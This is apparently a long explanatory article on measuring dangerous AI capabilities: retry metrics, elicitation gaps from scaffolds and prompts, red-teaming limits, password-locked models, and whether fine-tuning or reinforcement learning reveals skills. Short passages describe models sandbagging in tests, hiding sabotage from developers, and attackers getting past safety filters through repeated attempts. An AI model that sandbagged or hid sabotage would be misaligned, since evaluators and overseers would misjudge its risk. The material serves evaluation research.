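Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

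The trial also left little time for retries. People who completed the cell-growing task needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without, and for each of the three later tasks the median was two in both groups. These medians exclude anyone who ran out of time before succeeding. The 5.2% success rate already includes every retry that people had time for in eight weeks, so treating it as the success rate of a single attempt and using the pass@k formula to add retries by the same person would count those retries twice.

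Recognising errors was also a problem. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot wrong answers that an expert could discard immediately. If so, the same model could be much more useful to an expert than one would expect from its results with novices.

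The trial can't show how much newer models would help novices. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools and more practised users could all raise the success rate. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and didn't require participants to obtain materials, so a real project would face obstacles that they didn't.

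### When every attempt has to succeed

For some uses, one success in many attempts is not enough. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. An airline's booking agent, for example, has to handle every customer correctly, because serving one customer well doesn't make up for wrongly cancelling another's flight. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) uses the same measure for industrial maintenance, where repeating a failed operation is often impractical.

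If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate of all-k success is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

estimated all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview has an estimated 0.8% chance of succeeding three times in three attempts, because only one of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contains no failures. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 71%.

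The two measures can also rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 94%, but its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra was second, at 47%, though it ranked fifth on single-attempt success, at 58%. Astra did so well over 20 attempts because it almost never failed on a large share of the tasks. If it had a 58% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000.

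All-k success is the right measure of danger when a single failure would ruin the plan. An attacker who wants to disable five power stations at once, before their operators can warn each other, needs all five attacks to work. If each attack has a 90% chance of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. A model trying to hide sabotage from its developer over many tasks would likewise have to avoid detection every time.

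Safeguards against an attacker who can keep trying have to work on every attempt. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But he won't get 100 attempts if the developer bans his account after a few blocked requests and he can't easily open another.

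## Scaffolds, tools and prompts: measuring the elicitation gap

An attacker whose first attempt fails can rewrite the prompt, give the model a debugger or a web browser, change how the scaffold stores the model's notes, or have a second copy of the model criticise the first one's plan. These changes leave the model's weights (its trained parameters) as they were, but they can raise the success rate more than many extra attempts would. If the evaluators used a worse setup than the attacker will, they will underestimate what he can do.

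The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the performance a stated actor could obtain from the same model:

elicitation gap = success rate the actor could reach within his budget − success rate in the test

Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in 20% of attempts in a test. An amateur with $100 and free software might get the same model to succeed in 10% of attempts, while a professional team with three months and $100,000 might reach 60%. The elicitation gap, meaning the user's success rate minus the test's, is then −10 percentage points for the amateur and +40 for the professionals, so any estimate of it must specify the user and the budget. Both rates must also refer to the same tasks and the same number of attempts, or the gap will partly reflect differences in the tasks or extra attempts.

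AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists three ways in which malicious actors differ: skill at elicitation, access to compute, and knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses "elicitation gap" more loosely, for the observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with them. That is a good reason to distrust a low score, but a risk modeller can't use it to work out how much to add to it for a particular attacker.

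Evaluators can rarely watch real attackers, so they have to play the attacker themselves. When a new scaffold adds 15 points to a score, those points count toward the elicitation gap only if the original test lacked the scaffold and a real attacker would have it or something as good.

### How to measure the effect of one change

AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. The steps include establishing a baseline, deciding on a type of analysis, running a pilot study, keeping test answers from leaking into the tuning, and reporting both negative and positive results. The protocol also covers how to write prompts and build scaffolds, though AISI regards some of these norms as still evolving.

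Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a debugger helps a model find security flaws. She keeps the model, the tasks and the scoring the same, and splits the tasks at random into a development set and a test set. She then builds two versions of the scaffold that are identical except that only one includes the debugger. If she also improved the prompt in one version, she could not tell which change had helped.

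The model also needs the same compute with and without the debugger. With the debugger, it may use three times as many tokens per attempt because it reads the debugger's output and tries again. The evaluator can give the version without the debugger three times the token budget, or three attempts if the attacker could recognise a success. Otherwise, she might credit the debugger with a gain that the extra tokens alone would have produced.

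She tunes both versions on the development set by reading records of failed attempts and fixing what went wrong. Both need similar care, since almost any tool looks useful beside a poorly tuned baseline. After tuning, she runs both on the test set and reports the difference.

The test set is necessary because the scaffold that scores highest out of many usually owes part of its score to luck. If an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds once each on 50 tasks, and all of them have a true success rate of 50%, the best will score about 63% on average. On new tasks, that scaffold will average 50%.

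METR (2024) published guidelines on which failures evaluators should fix. *Spurious* failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal on ethical grounds, have an easy fix that works for almost any task, and METR wants evaluators to correct them even on the test set. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development set but count any that remain on the test set. *Trade-offs* fall between the two, because a fix for one task may harm another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. Evaluators can treat trade-offs as spurious or real, provided they have made a reasonable effort on the development set.

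The score depends on how evaluators correct spurious failures. Suppose a model solves ten of 40 test tasks and refuses six, for a raw score of 25%. METR allows evaluators to count the six refusals as successes, which gives 40%, or to remove the cause of the refusals and rerun those tasks. If the model then solves three of the six, its score is 32.5%, which is a better estimate of what someone who got past the refusals would achieve than the cautious upper figure of 40%. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the three types of failure behave as it expected.

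### Better tools and more attempts

An early example of a large gap comes from Project Naptime, a scaffold for finding security flaws. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tested it on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Meta had shown models a program's source code and asked for a single input that would trigger its flaw, with no room for reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state.

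Naptime let a model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime also checked automatically whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table gives average scores for GPT-4 Turbo. A perfect score is 1.00, and some tasks gave partial credit. The memory corruption results come from a corrected version of the tasks, because Glazunov and Brand found that some of the originals had an easy unintended solution.

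| Task type | Single reply, 1 attempt | Single reply, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to 20 times on the buffer overflow tasks, from Meta's published score of 0.05 to 1.00. That figure compares one attempt without tools to the best of 20 attempts with them. For a single attempt, the Naptime scaffold raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71. Taking the best of 20 attempts without the scaffold raised it only to 0.20, and every success in those runs was partial. Twenty single replies and one Naptime attempt of up to 16 steps use a similar number of model calls, although the calls differ in length. By that rough standard, the scaffold was a much better use of compute than repetition.

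On memory corruption, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.06 with one attempt and by 0.23 with 20. This may be because the tools let separate attempts explore different ideas, while single replies without tools mostly kept failing on the same tasks. An evaluator who compared only single attempts would have badly underestimated the gap for an attacker who could try 20 times.

The gap also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's single-attempt score on the buffer overflow tasks rose only from 0.01 to 0.04, and Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models struggled to combine so many tools. The prompt also affected scores. The original instructions did not mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 Naptime attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

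Naptime's designers were experts, so its results indicate what an expert attacker might have gained at the time. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with no outside help who has the model, a basic scaffold, a way to tell when an attack has worked, and eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They priced those eight hours at less than $36. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, whose weights are public, on 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them on average, with a single attempt of up to 20 rounds at each task.

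They tried three ways to improve that figure by spending more compute during a task. The attacker could start again from scratch, allow more rounds per attempt, or use *iterative prompt refinement*, in which the model reads the record of its latest failure and adds advice to the prompt for the next attempt. Refinement worked best. Within the budget, the success rate could rise by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to at least 81%.

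Much of that gain comes from having more than one attempt. If the model had a 58% chance on every task, a second independent attempt alone would take it to 82%. Because the tasks vary in difficulty, repetition helped less than that in practice, but the gain was still significant. It is fairer to compare refinement with the same number of plain attempts, since refinement needs only one extra call to the model each time. Wei and colleagues found that refinement did better in this comparison, so an evaluator who reports only pass@k can understate what this attacker would achieve.

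Refinement tunes the prompt on the same task that the attacker wants to solve. An attacker with a private copy of the target can do this, although it would be cheating in an experiment about new tasks. If the target locks him out after one failure, he has to prepare on other tasks and hope that the improvements carry over. Wei and colleagues tested this kind of preparation by having the model redesign its own scaffold, using 54 development tasks from the same competition. The model found better designs, but results varied widely between designs, and the search used a lot of compute. They concluded that an attacker with a small budget gains most from methods that usually need repeated attempts.

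The competition tasks were easy and the model is now old, so these percentages don't indicate what an attacker could gain today. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attacker could add a web browser or edit the prompts himself, both of which their rules excluded.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a hacking benchmark may represent very different improvements. To compare them, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40%, and a better prompt raises its score to 55%. If a model of the same family needs 5C of training compute to score 55% without the prompt, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

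Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results and ran no experiments. Many of the techniques they surveyed involved further training, but some left the weights unchanged. Showing the model a few solved examples improved its performance on one language benchmark as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have, though the gain was smaller on other benchmarks. Asking it to reason step by step was equivalent to using more than nine times the compute on many benchmarks, and a scaffold called LATS was equivalent to more than ten times on a programming benchmark. These are lower limits, because they often knew only that the improved model had beaten a particular larger one. They had little confidence in the individual figures but thought them informative as a group.

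The comparison leaves out the compute needed to run a technique. LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute as basic prompting, and simply repeating the basic prompt with that much compute might have produced some of the same gain. A gain of ten on programming also doesn't mean that the model improved at other tasks as much as it would have with ten times the training compute. For a risk modeller, the figures mainly show that people who can't afford to train a leading model can still improve one considerably.

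### One model in two harnesses

A much newer result shows that a scaffold can greatly affect a leading model's score. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9% in another.

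ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing memory, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fair comparison is within a row of this table:

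| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Extra spending can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. At high effort they cost about $19,000, compared with about $41,000 in the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. However, the harnesses differ in more than one way, so the results don't separate the effect of keeping the hidden reasoning from that of condensing the conversation.

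OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

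OpenAI offers both settings to ordinary customers and recommends them, so a customer could get far better performance than the Standard harness results suggested, with hardly any engineering. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep that harness, since it lets people compare different companies' models under the same conditions. But comparisons that mix results from the two setups are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

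These results are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the gap measured in a puzzle game can't simply be added to a cyber score. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Its score also measures how few moves a model needs compared with humans, so 62.7% is not a probability of success that a risk model could use. Long cyberattacks also depend on memory, and a scaffold that discarded the model's plans would probably do badly there too. But the scaffold in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment already summarised older work, so it would have avoided at least part of the problem.

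### What an attacker could find and what real use could bring out

Evaluators want to use elicitation results to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two such limits, which need different evidence.

*Human-bounding elicitation* aims to put an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting the model, building scaffolds for it or training it further. The evaluators set up a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and argue that it is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The red team probably has more people than there are likely terrorists, its members are probably more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research. If the red team can't get the model to do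 something, the terrorists probably can't either.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* aims to bound what a model might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. For example, a model might write poor attack code in every test but much better code when it recognises a real server. It might do worse in tests because it holds back on purpose (*sandbagging*), has a lasting aversion to harmful tasks, or imitates what a typical human would write when it could do better. Evaluators cannot rule this out just by using a larger red team. They have to argue that whatever holds the model back in the test would also have appeared in training, where they could remove it.

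That argument is fairly strong when a model is averse to harm. If developers include some dangerous tasks when training a model to help with everything, the aversion will probably show up and training can reduce it. The argument is much weaker for a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks, since those tasks may never come up in training. Redwood discusses training on the dangerous task itself as one remedy, but then it may be unclear whether the training revealed a capability or created it.

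The two limits can differ because of a single prompt. If a strange phrase unlocked a dangerous skill, 100 contractors or 100 criminals might search for months without finding it. The phrase could still appear by accident in the millions of documents that customers give the model.

### Whether elicitation ever ends

New prompting techniques have raised the scores of existing models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, lists several examples and concludes that it is hard to know whether any negative result is meaningful, because a better technique might overturn it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind AI evaluations. They argue that many of those assumptions cannot yet be justified well, and that regulators should require developers to state and defend them.

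Evaluators might try to answer this objection by working until the score stops rising. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much an extra unit of engineering effort would raise it. An evaluator could therefore report the score after 10, 40 and 160 hours of work on the scaffold. If it went from 20% to 35% and then to 38%, more work of the same kind would probably add little.

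But a score that levels off under one method can rise again under another. With single replies, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the corrected memory corruption tasks after ten attempts and after 20. Naptime reached 0.55 with the same model, so an evaluator who knew only the single-reply method might have mistaken 0.32 for the limit.

The objection is therefore right that no amount of testing can establish the most anyone could ever get from a model, because the evaluators would have to anticipate every future technique. Redwood accepts a version of this point, saying that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community.

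A narrower claim is easier to defend. An evaluator might say that, over the next three months, a group of five skilled criminals with $10,000 and published tools could not raise a model's success rate above 5%. She can support this with results from a red team that had more skill, more money and the same tools, and still fell well short of 5%. She could still be wrong, but others can test her claim. METR recommends that evaluators state that they don't expect another team to improve greatly on their results, and that another team then try to do so.

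The claim has to cover a limited period because methods spread. Before an expert publishes a new scaffold, perhaps only a few people could build it. Afterwards, an amateur may be able to download it, and his success rate can jump even though the model and his own skills haven't changed. An evaluator's estimate that was correct when she made it may be far too low a few months later.

Redwood proposes treating each period separately and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then restrict access or add safeguards when a new method makes the model more dangerous. If the weights are public or stolen, new tests can still show that the old limit no longer holds, but the developer can't take back the copies.

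## Whether further training reveals a capability or creates it

Suppose a model fails in all 200 attempts at exploiting flaws in a set of programs. An attacker trains it on 50 worked examples, and it then succeeds in 120 of 200 attempts on similar programs. The training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The initial failures don't show which, because a model that has a skill but doesn't use it gets the same score as a model that lacks it.

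Better prompts and scaffolds raise this problem less often because they don't change the model's parameters. *Fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, does change the parameters. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, so on their account the fine-tuned version is strictly a different model, and its success does not establish what the original could do.

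Whether further training reveals a capability or creates it affects who could use it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to elicit a capability the model already has. Teaching a new one takes more information, so the barrier is higher and more predictable.

### Recovering a skill that researchers hid

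Researchers can test how well training reveals skills by trying it on a model with a known hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer like a much weaker model. They tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Their main tests covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code, using models with about seven billion parameters.

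On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

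When the researchers trained the model on reference critiques of code, however, it never got back to the level it reached with the password. It came very close when they used critiques from a model that already had the full skill, so the reference critiques were the problem. Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left performance below the level reached with the password, however many the researchers used. An evaluator who has no expert examples of a dangerous task could therefore conclude that a model lacks a skill it has.

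The researchers also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded before this training. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution, and it failed for a model that initially produced random text.

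These were small models from 2024, and the researchers had trained them specifically to be good at the hidden tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that skills hidden for other reasons may be less prominent and harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that received it later, though still only a few.

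### Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills

Nobody deliberately hides the skills of ordinary models, so researchers have to use a model's successes before further training to infer what it could already do. In 2025 this led to a dispute over reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer. This kind of training had greatly improved models' reasoning, and many people believed it taught them new ways to solve problems.

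*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they came from, on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at some problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

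Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing successes more frequent and added no new kinds of reasoning. On a set of competition problems, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though that check covered only two problems. When the researchers instead trained a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, it beat its base version at every number of attempts. They took this to mean that the small model had learned something new.

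One objection is that a base model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and has more chances to do so when given many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another AI model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked that model's reliability by hand.

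Lucky answers can't be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also overtook the further-trained model in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass every test. Lucky answers are harder to rule out in competition mathematics, because the researchers checked only a handful of those problems by hand.

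Evidence from sampling methods supports Yue and colleagues' view. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got large improvements from base models without further training. Their method raises the model's probability for each complete answer to a power, which favours answers that were already likely. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to calculate this for each one, so the program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

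Karan and Du's method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on a programming benchmark outside the training material. It uses extra compute for each answer, but needs no examples and nothing to check the answers. The base models must therefore already have had most of what reinforcement learning appeared to add on those benchmarks.

Later work found the same for an easier benchmark. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong when it gave its most likely answer and got right after training. When the researchers sampled the base model's answers at random, 23.5% were correct, and the model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Longer training improved reasoning modestly, but most of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

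### Training on tasks that a model never solves

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from when every attempt fails, because no attempt scores better than the others. Several research groups have overcome this by giving the model some help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. The researchers first gave it partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed them all. For about 450 training steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, but by the end it solved nearly all the tasks.

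*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier versions of a task had a similar effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a little guidance from a teacher on selected problems improved pass@256 more consistently than plain reinforcement learning. Because Yue and colleagues studied methods without such help, these results are compatible with theirs, but they do show that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its base version achieves in any practical number of attempts.

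The result also depends on which parts of a skill the model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested whether models could learn to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. If a model had first learned to use each kind of fact separately, reinforcement learning gave it an advantage that remained after 512 attempts. If it had memorised examples of the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning caught up within 32 attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its current ability.

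The length of training also matters. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied very small models that played puzzle games. A familiar tool, such as a key, usually worked, but after two failures it was better to try a different one. The researchers had written all the training data, so they knew exactly how often it showed this switch. The model learned to switch in 21 of 30 training runs when the data showed it in 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions, but in none of 90 runs when the data showed it in 1 in 232 or less often. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, the model learned it in 15 of 20 runs.

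The algorithm made attempts in groups, and it could learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of such groups predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about ten expected groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80.

Suppose the same numbers applied to a model whose attempts at an exploit succeed 0.1% of the time. In groups of 16 attempts, about 1.6% of the groups would contain a success, so the model would need about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts, to have an even chance of learning. The actual threshold would depend on the training method and the size of the model. But an evaluator who stopped after 5,000 attempts would probably see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning can't produce the skill.

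### A skill that was there within how many attempts

Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, randomly chosen words would eventually form a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Harding and Sharadin's random program, UNIFORM, would produce a given 20-token answer about once in 10<sup>94</sup> attempts. If one success in any number of attempts were enough to show a capability, training could never create a capability that consists of writing text.

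The claim that a capability "was already there" needs to specify a number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' results support the claim that base models could solve most of the problems within about a thousand attempts. The *RL Grokking Recipe* result also depends on a limit, because a model that never succeeds in 1,000 attempts may still have a success rate of one in a million, and no practical test would distinguish that from zero.

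How much further training should count as revealing a capability, rather than creating it, depends on the user. Training that raises a success rate from 0.1% to 60% saves money for an attacker who can make and check thousands of attempts, but it lets him do little that he couldn't do before. An attacker who gets only one attempt goes from almost certain failure to probable success.

Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can also make a long task possible in practice. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, with no chance to retry. It completes the whole attack about once in 90,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 97%, the model completes the attack 38% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but completing the whole attack with it would have taken too many attempts to be practical.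 Training therefore appears to reveal the capability if evaluators test the individual steps, and to create it if they test the whole attack.

### Comparing the training that two models need

One criterion is that further training reveals a capability if it takes far less data or compute than teaching the skill to a comparable model that lacks it. Similarly, a person who studied French at school may be fluent again after a week in France, while a beginner needs years.

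Donoway and colleagues give a way to measure how much a model learns. Before it trains on each example, they record its surprise at the correct answer, which is −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits if the model gave that answer a probability of p. They add up the surprise over all n examples and subtract what the final model would still find surprising in n new ones:

excess description length = total surprise during training − n × average surprise of the final model

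For example, suppose two models start by guessing on questions with four options, at 2 bits of surprise per question. After 1,000 examples, both average 0.1 bits on new questions. If the first model learned everything from one example, its total surprise during training was 2 bits plus 999 times 0.1, or 101.9 bits. Subtracting the 100 bits it would have accumulated at 0.1 bits per example leaves 1.9. If the second model's surprise fell steadily throughout training, its total was about 1,050 bits, which leaves 950 after the same subtraction. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed 500 times as much information.

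*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models on tasks from arithmetic to complex reasoning. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes took only one example. The researchers also ran controlled experiments that varied whether a model had relevant knowledge beforehand. The results supported a causal link between having that knowledge and needing less information.

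*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of parameters that training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Changes to so few parameters can hold very little information about a task, so most of the skill was probably already in the model.

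Learning a capability from a small amount of training doesn't by itself show that the model already had it, so the criterion needs a comparison model. A single training example can teach a model a password it has never seen. But a model with no hacking skill would learn the password just as quickly, so the comparison correctly counts the password as taught.

The evaluator has to specify the comparison model, and choosing one is harder when the model being tested already has some of the parts of a skill. The models in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* learned to combine two skills that they already had separately. They would probably need much less training than a model that had neither skill, so the criterion might count the combination as revealed. But it would count as taught if the comparison model also had both skills and had not yet combined them, because the tested models would then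 have no advantage.

She also has to hold the training method fixed because, as Donoway and colleagues note, different methods can extract different amounts of information from the same data. They also warn that the model may mostly learn the format of an answer from the first examples, which looks like quickly recovering a skill, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Fast learning suggests that a model already had a skill, but slow learning is weaker evidence that it lacked the skill. The password-locked models had their skills, yet training on poor examples did not fully recover them, and reinforcement learning sometimes failed altogether. If a model improves little after 1,000 examples, it may lack the skill, or the examples may be unsuitable.

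A risk modeller often doesn't need to know whether training revealed a capability or created it, as long as she knows how much training the model needed. If it took twenty public examples and $100 of compute, almost anyone could repeat it, whereas few attackers could if it took 100,000 expert examples and $5 million.

### When anyone can train the model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers controls who can train the model. Outsiders can send prompts, and if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, it can inspect the examples and refuse dangerous ones. Attackers are then mostly limited to prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they acknowledge that this leaves out what users could do by fine-tuning. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with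 the data and hardware can train the model, so a test that uses only prompts may badly understate the danger.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, an approach they call *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges by writing and running code.

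Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with models whose weights were already public, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the models.

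This approach avoids having to decide whether a capability was latent. If OpenAI's training had made gpt-oss dangerous, a capable attacker might have been able to do the same, and the harm would have been no less if the skill was new. As with any red team, the result is reassuring only if OpenAI's researchers were more capable than the attackers they stood in for. They probably were more capable than most criminals, but it is less clear that they were more capable than a government with its own AI laboratory and secret data on weapons.

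The comparison with other open models also measures only the risk added by one more release. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release can pass this test while the total risk keeps growing. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because it uses a fixed level, but it relies on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

Others can also use one group's training if that group publishes the weights, much as they can use a published scaffold. Suppose only five groups could afford the $5 million of training in the earlier example. If one of them puts its trained version online, a modeller who counts only the attackers able to do the training themselves will count too few.

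## What successes and failures in a test prove

If a model takes over a simulated network even once, and nothing went wrong with the test, it can succeed under those conditions. An attacker who copies the setup and faces a similar network can expect a similar success rate, and one with a better setup will probably do at least as well. Evaluators learn less from failures, which put an upper bound on the success rate only for the setup in which they occurred.

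### Intervals for a few attempts

The result of a ten-attempt test is consistent with a wide range of success rates. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate that range, excludes rates so low that the test would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing at least as many successes as observed. It also excludes rates so high that the test would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing as few successes as observed, or fewer. The last column of the table shows what each interval implies for an attacker who makes three independent attempts.

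| Result | 95% interval for p | Chance of success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April) | 7% to 65% | 19% to 96% |
| 6 of 10 (the same test, May) | 26% to 88% | 60% to 99.8% |
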